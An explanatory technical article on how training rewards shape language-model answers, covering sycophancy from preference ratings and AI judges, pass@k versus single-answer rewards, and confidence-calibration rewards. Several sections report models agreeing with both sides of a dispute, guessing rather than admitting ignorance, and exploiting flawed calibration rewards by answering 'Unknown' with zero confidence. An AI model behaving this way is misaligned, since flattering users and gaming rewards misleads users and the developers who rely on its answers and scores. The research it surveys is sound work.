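A developer who trains on preference ratings could unintentionally reward a model for giving opposite answers to the two sides of a dispute. Preference data usually consists of people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. A rater therefore sees only replies to one side, and nothing in the data penalizes the model for contradicting them when it answers the other side.

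It is less clear how strongly real preference data rewards agreement. Cheng and colleagues examined advice conversations for *ELEPHANT* and found that 38% of preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable replies were in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

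Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with valid claims, as a good assistant should. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Whether raters favor sycophancy therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

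Yang and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. After learning to predict text, the models went through instruction tuning, in which they imitate example replies, and then preference training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models already had at least 92% of their later score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The shares of ELEPHANT pairs in which the models cleared both sides were less regular:

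| Model | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The first column reflects the label preference described above, and Tülu 3's later figures may too, since the final model also cleared 99.4% of posters whom the Reddit community had blamed. Preference training lowered the rate for SmolLM3 and raised it for the other two. These results are evidence against preference training as the main cause in these models, but human approval could still have contributed indirectly, because many of the example replies used for instruction tuning came from stronger models that had gone through preference training.

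Developers can also introduce the pressure through an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the judge favored these values and 36.9% when it favored their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

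### When different answers are legitimate

Two users can receive different answers for good reasons. They may have supplied different facts. The full penalty for varying answers across contexts applies only when the context gives no evidence about the truth. Users may also want different amounts of detail, or be asking about a matter of taste. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models (2025)*, a review of sycophancy measurement, warns that tests that give the user an invented identity may fail to distinguish personalization from sycophancy.

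A tester can hold the facts constant by putting both sides in a single prompt. *Not Your Typical Sycophant (2026)* presents a factual question as a bet between the user and a friend, so the model can't side with both. It also uses bets between two of the user's friends to show how the model answers when the user has no stake. Swapping who holds which view leaves the facts unchanged, so any change in the model's choice must come from chance, the order of presentation or favoring one party. This method avoids the lost details that Wang found in the flipped stories, but it is less like ordinary use, in which an assistant usually hears one side.

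A score should separate differences in detail from differences that favor the user's side. *Poli-Bias (2026)* asks models to analyze international conflicts and changes only the user's nationality. It sorts each pair of replies into a shift toward the user's country, a shift away from it, a difference without direction, or no difference. A longer or simpler explanation with the same conclusion would count as a difference without direction. The score is the average over all pairs, with +1 for each shift toward the user's country, −1 for each shift away and 0 for the rest. If 96 of 256 pairs shifted toward the user's country and 32 shifted away, the score would be 0.25. A score of zero can hide many shifts that cancel out, so the counts matter as well.

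Tests on matters of taste show why the score has to take the topic into account. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, stated opposite opinions on 25 topics to Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, and asked each time whether it agreed. It usually agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, and did the same for tea and coffee. A tester might reasonably excuse this as politeness. But the model accepted false statements about well-established facts less than 6% of the time. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the reverse about as often, which suggests a stable preference that happened to match the user's rather than sycophancy.

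On factual questions, a user's opinion can be evidence. If users are right 80% of the time on some subject and the model knows nothing about it, moving toward their view is sensible. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures both whether a model accepts correct suggestions and whether it resists incorrect ones. A model that accepts 90% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the incorrect ones is selective, while one that accepts 90% of both is just agreeing. A test that used only incorrect suggestions would miss models that never accept a correction.

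That fault can result from attempts to reduce sycophancy. Buchan shifted the Llama model's internal activity in a direction associated with disagreement. This greatly reduced its agreement with both sides on matters of taste, but it also cut its agreement with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round, by 20%. A test with only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with those even before the change.

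Cheng and colleagues sampled one reply per prompt, so a model whose verdict on the same story varied between samples would sometimes have cleared both narrators by chance. Sampling each version several times, as in consistency checks, would separate this random variation from the effect of changing the narrator.

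## What rewards for correct answers and for best-of-k teach

Preference ratings can teach a model to side with whoever asks. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward the model for correct answers instead. Whether its answers then agree with one another depends on how the reward is defined. For the ten questions the model can't tell apart, rewarding each right answer favors always saying "yes", while rewarding at least one right answer among ten favors something close to a coin flip. Both kinds of training start from a model that has already learned a range of answers from text.

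### Pretraining copies the spread in the text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and the logarithmic score measures how well it does. Suppose this text answers "yes" to 70% of questions like the ten, and nothing in the wording shows which ones. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so pretraining moves the model toward saying "yes" 70% of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues formalize Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that this training removes any mismatch a model can easily correct in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a common factor, and rescale all probabilities so that they still sum to 1. When the factor is 1, the slope of the model's score with respect to the factor has the same size as the gap between the total probability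 the model gives these texts and their actual share of the training distribution. A model flexible enough to adjust the factor should therefore end up with almost no gap. This result covers only the total for a large group of texts, so the model can still be badly calibrated on a particular question.

The training text also contains errors, which the model learns to copy during pretraining. But Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make mistakes even if every training text were true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in the autumn.

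### Rewards for one right answer at a time

The simplest form of reinforcement learning draws answers from the model, rewards each with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and makes the rewarded answers more likely. The expected reward is single-answer accuracy. On the ten questions, this is 0.3 + 0.4 × *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model says "yes". Training therefore pushes the model from 70% "yes" toward 100%, and the contradictions disappear. The model is then wrong on three questions in every sample, and its answers show no doubt.

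A real training run may stop before it gets that far. If training can adjust only the model's log-odds of saying "yes", the slope becomes 0.4 × *q* × (1 − *q*). This is 0.084 at 70% but 0.004 at 99%, so progress slows as the model nears certainty.

Contradictions can also survive when no answer is more likely to be right than the others. If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, every date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that always says 3 July earns the same reward on average as one that names a random date every time, so rewarding correct answers doesn't train the model to settle on one date.

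The evidence mostly fits this account. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same loss in open models. In Gao and colleagues' work, models trained for correctness gave at least 99% confidence to most of their wrong answers. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models trained this way often had a lower pass@k at large *k* than their pretrained versions, which had kept more variety.

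### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to admit ignorance either. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" always scores 0, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its grading instructions could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

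Pass@k provides the same incentive. A wrong guess costs nothing, and an "I don't know" uses up one of the *k* chances.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering "yes" to the ten questions would earn an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per question, so the model should decline all ten. With a threshold of 50%, it should always say "yes". Mixing "yes" and "no" never helps, because the expected score is still a weighted average of each reply's expected score.

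### The weight that pass@k gives each prompt

A developer who expects users to draw several samples and check them can train on pass@k directly. From here on, *p* is the model's chance of success on a particular prompt. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chain rule gives

gradient of pass@k = *k* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × gradient of *p*.

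The factor (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) is the chance that the other *k* − 1 samples all fail, which is the only case in which one more success matters. Ordinary training on right answers gives every prompt a weight of 1. The table compares this with the weights from pass@2, pass@8 and the logarithmic score, whose weight is 1/*p*:

| Chance of success on the prompt | Right answers | Pass@2 | Pass@8 | Logarithmic score |
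|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.96 | 6.9 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

Training on pass@8 gives a prompt more weight than ordinary training does only if the model succeeds on it less than about 26% of the time. It gives almost no weight to prompts that the model usually gets right.

None of these weights is negative, so on a single prompt with a known answer, pass@k and pass@1 both push the model toward a higher chance of the right answer. A model that could learn every prompt separately would do best on both by always being right, and would gain nothing from covering.

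### How the credit reaches individual samples

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this gradient into a practical training rule. The program draws *n* answers to a prompt, where *n* is at least *k*, and checks each one. It considers every possible set of *k* answers and gives each set a score of 1 if it contains a right answer. An answer's credit is the total score of all the sets it belongs to, divided by the number of sets. A short formula gives the result without listing the sets:

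- a right answer earns *k*/*n*;
- a wrong answer earns *k*/*n* times the chance that *k* − 1 of the other answers, chosen at random, include a right one.

Suppose *n* is 10, *k* is 5, and three of the first nine answers are right. If the tenth is right too, it earns 0.5. If it is wrong, 15 of the 126 ways to choose four of the other nine contain no right answer, so it earns 0.5 × (1 − 15/126), or about 0.44. Being right adds only about 0.06, because four of the others will probably include a right answer already. If all nine others are wrong, a right answer still earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing.

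On a single prompt, giving credit to wrong answers doesn't reward covering, because all wrong answers in the same batch earn the same amount, whether they repeat one mistake or make seven different ones. The credit only reduces the advantage of being right when other samples are likely to succeed. Walder and Karkhanis trained their models with a less noisy version that subtracts what the rest of each set would have scored. For right-or-wrong rewards, wrong answers then earn nothing, and a right answer earns credit only in sets where it is the sole success. In the example, the tenth answer would earn 0.06 for being right and 0 for being wrong, the same difference as before. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same sole-success rule for an earlier method by Tang and colleagues, which uses a single set containing all the samples.

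### When one prompt's gain is another's loss

The two objectives can conflict once the model can't treat prompts separately. In the running example, the chance of success is *q* on the seven "yes" questions and 1 − *q* on the three "no" questions, so anything that helps one group hurts the other. The slope of the average pass@k is

0.7 × *k* × (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1) − 0.3 × *k* × *q*^(*k* − 1).

For a model that says "yes" 70% of the time and a *k* of 10, each "yes" question has a weight of 0.0002 and each "no" question a weight of 0.40. The three "no" questions therefore outweigh the seven "yes" questions, and the slope is −0.12. Pass@10 training makes this model say "yes" less often until it reaches 52%, the best rate for pass@10, and accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.51. Ordinary training has a slope of +0.4 at every point, so it would push the same model toward always saying "yes".

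Prompts don't have to look identical for this to happen. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, call this negative interference and derive exactly when it sets pass@k against pass@1. They give each prompt an agreement score, which is the dot product of the gradient of its own success rate and the gradient of average accuracy. A negative score means that improving the model on this prompt tends to lower its average accuracy. A small step of pass@k training lowers pass@1 if

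the average over prompts of (pass@k weight × agreement score) is negative.

In the running example, measured in terms of *q*, the agreement score is +0.4 for each "yes" question and −0.4 for each "no" question. The plain average is +0.16. It can never be negative because it is the squared length of the average gradient. With pass@10 weights, the average is −0.05.

A conflict can occur only if some prompts have negative scores and carry enough weight, which usually means that they are hard. Barakat and colleagues prove that a conflict appears once *k* is large enough if all the strongly interfering prompts are harder than all the others. For the model that says "yes" 70% of the time, the conflict begins at *k* = 3.

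The paper's smallest example closely resembles covering. Two prompts look almost the same to a simple model but have opposite right answers, and the model succeeds on one 86% of the time and on the other 10%. One large step of pass@10 training raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. Mixing the two answers reduces accuracy only slightly because they are equally common.

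### Tests on language models

Barakat and colleagues then looked for the conflict in two open reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using problems from the MATH benchmark. They kept only the problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones. The average agreement score was positive in both models but became negative with pass@k weights. In the smaller model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. Removing medium-difficulty problems makes a conflict easier to find, and the researchers measured gradients only for the models' final hidden layer.

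A full training run avoided both shortcuts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, was trained on pass@8 for 500 steps and tested on 500 other problems, with 32 samples per problem. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
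| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

By the end of training, all eight samples were wrong on about 73 of the 500 problems, down from 81, but each single sample was wrong more often. The gradients began to conflict as pass@1 fell, as the theory predicts. The comparison is with the untrained model, and there was no matching run with ordinary rewards, so some of the fall in pass@1 could be a side effect of any further training. Barakat and colleagues also caution that they tested only one small model with one value of *k*, and that accuracy might recover later in training.

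### The case for best-of-k rewards

Walder and Karkhanis compared the two kinds of reward directly by training Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old models, with ordinary rewards (*k* = 1) and with pass@8 rewards. They used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that test abstract reasoning.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained with *k* = 1 | Pass@1, trained with *k* = 8 | Pass@16, trained with *k* = 1 | Pass@16, trained with *k* = 8 |
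|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, code | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama, code | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama, ARC puzzles | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and code, pass@8 training lowered single-answer accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. Small differences in these figures are unreliable. For Llama on code with ordinary rewards, the published pass@2 is only 0.07 points above pass@1, but pass@4 is another 1.8 points higher. That pattern is impossible without noise, because each extra sample cannot add more than the one before. The direction is the same in all four comparisons, though.

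The puzzle results are the best evidence for best-of-k rewards. Gemma found a right answer at least once during training for 84% of the training puzzles with pass@8 rewards, compared with 12% with ordinary rewards, where it then stopped improving. A model can only learn from successes it samples, and ordinary training tends to concentrate on puzzles the model already solves. Pass@8 gives almost no weight to those puzzles and gives a puzzle with a 2% success rate almost seven times its ordinary weight. Pass@8 training also improved the model's single answers.

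A developer may be able to raise pass@k without lowering pass@1. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with *k* = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to *k* = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k than a model trained the ordinary way for every *k* above 1 that they tested, and its pass@1 was no lower.

Noise in the training rule may cause part of the remaining drawback. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows that the credits in the sole-success version are never negative, so they don't average to zero within a batch. Subtracting a suitable baseline corrects this without changing the objective. The correction cut an estimate of gradient noise by 77% in one model and improved pass@256 by 5.2% and 2.4% in the two models tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning was still competitive when users drew very few samples.

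The benefit is also limited on the hardest problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all of 128 attempts. Training on pass@k didn't help the model solve more of them, and larger values of *k* gave worse results. If every sample in a batch is wrong, every sample gets the same credit and the model learns nothing, however much weight the prompt has in theory. Qu and colleagues add that when a right answer appears, giving credit to wrong ones makes it stand out less. Under the simple credit rule above, with one right answer among eight samples and a *k* of 4, each wrong answer earns 3/7 as much credit as the right one.

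Showing the model the beginning of a human-written solution during training and letting it finish the rest did help. The model then solved more of the hard problems even without the hint. Pass@k training can make a model worse at easy problems as it gets better at hard ones, but ordinary training can have the opposite effect. When easy problems were added to ordinary training, the model improved quickly on those but solved fewer hard ones than if it had trained on the hard ones alone.

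### A blend of every *k*

The logarithmic score lies between these extremes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that

gradient of ln *p* = the sum over all *k* of (1/*k*) × gradient of pass@k.

Ordinary training on right answers keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps as many terms as there are samples per prompt by changing one divisor. Ordinary training adds up the updates from the right answers and divides by the number of samples, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of right answers. If only one of 16 samples is right, its update therefore counts 16 times as much as in ordinary training.

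On the ten questions, the full sum is highest when the model says "yes" 70% of the time, as in pretraining. With only the first two terms, the best model still always says "yes". With three terms the best share is 88%, and with eight it is 71%. More samples therefore restore the mix of answers that ordinary training removes, but only in proportion to the model's uncertainty. MaxRL never favors the nearly even split that is best for pass@10.

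In the paper's experiments, MaxRL did at least as well as standard methods on both single answers and repeated sampling. On mathematics, when a perfect verifier picked the right answer, it needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same result. So a reward that gives extra weight to hard prompts doesn't have to reduce single-answer accuracy on real tasks, even though the optimal policy under that reward has an accuracy of 0.58 instead of 0.70 when the model can't tell the questions apart.

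### Rewarding several right solutions

Some users want several different right answers, which pass@k doesn't reward either. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. Someone who wants to prevent another outage needs the whole list. But pass@k and MaxRL depend only on the chance that an answer is acceptable, so a model that always replies "power supply" gets a perfect score. Tsui and colleagues instead give each accepted answer credit for what the group of answers would lose without it. A repeated answer earns nothing, and neither does one that adds an unnecessary fault to a cause already found. In their tests on logic problems, this method recovered most of the separate causes, while methods that scored each answer alone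 recovered at most a quarter.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematical reasoning. Its method measures how similar the right solutions to a problem are and gives unusual ones a larger share of the reward. Suppose three of eight solutions are right, and two of those three are identical in meaning while the third is completely different. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, the identical solutions earn about 0.92 each, the different one earns 1.16, and the five wrong ones earn nothing. The total is still 3, so the model can't gain reward through variety alone. The larger of two small models trained this way averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, 8 points more than with DAPO, a standard method without a reward for diversity.

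Other diversity rewards do reinforce wrong answers. Hamid and colleagues score a set of attempts by multiplying its average reward by its diversity, then reinforce every attempt in a good set equally, including the failures. They tested this mainly on navigation games, where many routes can reach the goal, and it raised both the success rate and the share of games solved in at least one of several attempts. The same rule would be harmful on the ten questions. If the diversity of four answers counts as 1 when both "yes" and "no" appear and 0 otherwise, a model that always says "yes" scores zero, and the highest-scoring model says "yes" about 56% of the time. A diversity reward is therefore safe only if it counts differences among right answers, or if the task has many right answers.

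### Covering or useful variety

Pass@8 training raised Gemma's single-sample accuracy on the puzzles from 2% to 27%. Spreading guesses across answers doesn't improve single-sample accuracy, so the best-of-k rewards must also have taught the model to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before.

The results on mathematics and code are harder to interpret. Compared with ordinary training, pass@8 training gave models that were right less often but solved more problems in at least one attempt. The models may have learned to spread their guesses, or they may have kept variety from pretraining that ordinary rewards would have removed. Qu and colleagues consider the second explanation the main effect of pass@k training. But in the run by Barakat and colleagues, single-answer accuracy fell below its starting point while pass@8 rose, and preserving existing variety wouldn't produce that. Still, earlier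 training had already shaped this model, so the run may partly have restored variety that the model once had.

None of these experiments reports which wrong answers the models gave. The gradients do conflict, and covering is the best strategy wherever a model can't tell prompts apart, but the evidence doesn't yet show that language models learn to cover from pass@k rewards. A direct test would record the full distribution of answers before and after training, using a model trained with ordinary rewards as a control. If a model learns to cover, its second-choice answers should become more common even on questions where its first choice was right. If it learns to solve harder problems, mainly right answers should become more common, and the improvement should exceed what a fixed list of common guesses achieves.

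## Training models to state alternatives and probabilities

A model that can't tell ten questions apart can answer each with "70% likely yes, 30% likely no" instead of always answering "yes" or contradicting itself. Every user then gets the same answer and learns how unsure the model is, which a single "yes" or "no" can't show. Developers can train a model to reply this way if honest probabilities earn the highest reward.

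### One answer with a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give one answer and state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, that the answer was right. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

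If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so honest confidence is best whatever the answer. That leaves *p*², which is highest for the likeliest answer. On the ten questions, the expected rewards are:

| Reply | Expected reward |
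|---|---|
| Always "yes", 70% confident | 0.49 |
| Always "yes", 100% confident | 0.40 |
| "Yes" (70% confident) in 70% of replies, "no" (30% confident) in the rest | 0.37 |
| "Yes" in 70% of replies, "no" in the rest, always 58% confident | 0.34 |
| Always "no", 30% confident | 0.09 |

The model in the third row doesn't really contradict itself, because 30% confidence in "no" means the same as 70% confidence in "yes". The model in the fourth row is calibrated, since 58% of its answers are right, but it does contradict itself. It gives some users a 58% probability of "yes" and others a 58% probability of "no", and these add up to 116%.

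When two answers are equally likely to be correct, either one earns a reward of 0.25 if the model honestly states 50% confidence. Different users may therefore still get different answers, but each will also see that confidence.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Without the correctness term, an honest "yes" with 70% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer, such as "Tuesday", gets 0 if the model gives it zero confidence. Rewarding only accurate confidence therefore encourages deliberate mistakes. The correctness term fixes this because an honest answer with confidence *p* then has an expected reward of *p*², which is never below 0.

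The fix fails if a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared error. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5 this is −0.19, so answering "Tuesday" with zero confidence scores higher. An honest attempt scores higher only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range in which lying scores higher but never eliminates it, because when *p* is small enough the penalty exceeds any fixed multiple of *p*.

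Damani and colleagues' general condition is that, at any stated confidence *p*, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most the reward for correctness. For the squared error, the difference is 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which has no upper limit. A bounded penalty can also be too large. If a developer doubles the squared error and leaves the correctness reward at 1, an honest attempt earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 50%.

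Models do learn to exploit such rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several texts, some of which the researchers had removed. The table shows accuracy after training:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
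|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As expected from the formulas, the relative loss was greatest on hard questions, where honest attempts have the lowest expected reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. On one set of mathematics problems, both the doubled squared error and the logarithmic penalty brought accuracy close to zero, while on another the doubled squared error made almost no difference. Reducing the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth kept accuracy near the level of correctness training.

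Tan and colleagues also connect safe rewards to the confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues, where, at a threshold of *t*, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that states a confidence of *q* can count as answering at every threshold below *q* and declining at every threshold above it. If we average the score over thresholds with weight 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*², which is the reward used by Damani and colleagues. One stated probability thus serves users with different tolerances for mistakes, because each can choose the confidence below which to ignore an answer.

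### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create real uncertainty. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

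| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the confidence term reduced accuracy little or not at all. The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error equal to its error rate, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that claims near-certainty every time would produce the same figures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that model was not trained to state its confidence and the testers had to prompt it for one afterwards. A fairer comparison is with a second model of the same size, trained only to judge the first one's answers. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and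 0.24 on the other datasets.

Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than instructing the model to think about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the confidence-trained model achieved 0.09 without this analysis. On mathematics problems, confidence training reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

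Damani and colleagues also checked whether confidence was consistent across samples. They drew several answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. The confidence-trained model's totals clustered near 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-trained model's totals did. Some users could therefore still receive incompatible answers, each with high confidence.

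### Several alternatives in one reply

When there are more than two possible answers, a single answer with a confidence leaves out the alternatives. A doctor who reads "Appendicitis, 40%" doesn't learn what else to test for. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained a model to list *K* different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. A separate format reward discourages repeated answers and, if only one answer can be right, confidences that add up to more than 1.

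An answer that is correct with probability *p* and listed with confidence *p* adds *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the expected reward. This amount increases with *p*, so the best list contains the *K* most likely answers with their true probabilities. When *K* = 1, the amount is *p*², as before.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers on each of three tasks. The first task was to name possible diagnoses from a patient's details and symptoms, and several could be correct. The second used HotpotQA questions, which have one right answer, with some paragraphs missing. The third used short programming problems that many programs can solve. The comparison model learned to give one answer with a confidence level, and the researchers sampled it three times.

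| Task | Method | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Calibration error of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | One list | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | Three samples | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | One list | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | Three samples | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | One list | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

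For the lists, the "one answer" is the first entry. The lists contained more right answers on every task, and they needed fewer than half as many tokens as three separate samples because the model reasoned only once. But on diagnosis, a user who reads only the first entry would be right 12 points less often. One possible reason is that the reward ignores the order of the list, so nothing trains the model to put its best answer first. The large gain in programming should be read with some caution, because the untrained model already got 37% right when it was just asked for a list. Small differences are also unreliable. In a version of the HotpotQA test without confidence training, the published success rate was 17% for three samples and 19% for one, which would be impossible without noise.

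The HotpotQA lists were badly calibrated because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the three answers had to be right. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. A calibrated list has to leave some probability for "none of these".

### Why listing everything doesn't pay

Coverage alone would reward a model for listing every possible answer. The Brier score removes this advantage, because a list of *m* options with equal probabilities scores 2/*m* − 1/*m* = 1/*m* whichever option is right, so a list of 100 scores 0.01.

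On the ten questions, an even split between "yes" and "no" always includes the right answer, but it scores 0.50 instead of 0.58 because it doesn't show that "yes" is more likely. With three answers whose chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, equal weights score 0.33 and honest weights score 0.46. Adding an unlikely alternative to a list does no harm if its stated probability is equally low. The list-level reward of Puri and colleagues also gives honest weights a higher score than equal ones, but by a smaller margin, because it averages the squared errors while counting right answers in full. On the ten questions with two entries per list, it gives 0.79 for honest weights and 0.75 for equal ones.

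### Learning probabilities from one sampled option

Sometimes a developer learns only whether the option the system chose was right. For example, an office that forwards a court letter to the wrong department may find out that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) explains a reward that works in this case, found in an open model called eve-rlcd. The program draws option *a* with the model's probability *pₐ* and gives the reward *cₐ* − *pₐ*, where *cₐ* is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong.

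Standard reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction of the reward times the gradient of ln *pₐ*. Since *pₐ* × ∇ln *pₐ* = ∇*pₐ*, where ∇ means the gradient, the average update is

Σ *pₐ*(*cₐ* − *pₐ*)∇ln *pₐ* = Σ (*cₐ* − *pₐ*)∇*pₐ* = ½ ∇[1 − Σ (*pₐ* − *cₐ*)²].

The expression in square brackets is the Brier score, so the average update is half its gradient.

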